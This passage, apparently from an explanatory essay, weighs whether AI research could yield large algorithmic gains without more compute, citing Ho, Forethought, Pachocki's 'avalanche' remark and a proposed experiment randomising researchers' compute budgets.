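Ho thinks compute will probably be a major constraint on progress, mainly because so much past progress seems to have depended on larger training runs. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before looking into the evidence, but still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme case, a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

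Ho is right only if valuable future ideas, like past ones, need larger training runs to produce their gains. He argues that ideas with large gains at constant compute must be hard to find, or researchers would have found them already. His argument is weakest for data, which he considers the more likely source of recent gains. AI researchers might continue those gains by building better tasks for reinforcement learning, even if they never found another breakthrough like the Transformer.

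Forethought expects AI researchers to find learning algorithms that need far less data than today's. People learn from much less text than language models do, which shows that such algorithms are possible but not that AI could find one with a fixed number of chips. AI could do so only if large improvements are within reach at the current scale and researchers can recognise them without running ever larger experiments.

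Past growth in compute may have made it easier to keep improving algorithms once compute stops growing. On the scale-dependent view, every increase in compute makes new ideas worthwhile, and researchers may not have had time to explore the newest ones. Forethought's notes on scale dependence therefore conclude that it can support either side of the debate over whether progress would continue. Scale dependence lowers estimates of past progress at constant compute, but it also makes the past a poorer guide, because a freeze at 10^27 FLOP might leave far more to discover than a freeze at 10^18 would have.

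OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raises a similar possibility. He writes that researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as early as 2027. He points to mathematics, where OpenAI's models began to solve one open problem after another once the company upgraded to a better one.

The mistaken data rule is evidence for both sides. The leading laboratories followed it for about two years, although experiments with tiny models could have exposed most of the error. But correcting it helped mainly in large training runs.

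Pachocki acknowledges that the comparison with mathematics is limited because deep learning relies more on experiments. Testing a pretraining idea requires training a model, whereas a computer can check a proof without doing so. An avalanche of algorithmic progress at constant compute would require many good ideas that people have overlooked, and small tests that can distinguish them from ideas that fail at scale.

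To test how much research depends on compute, Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as much, a shortage of chips would do little to slow algorithmic progress. The hardest part would be checking whether their discoveries still worked in the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford.
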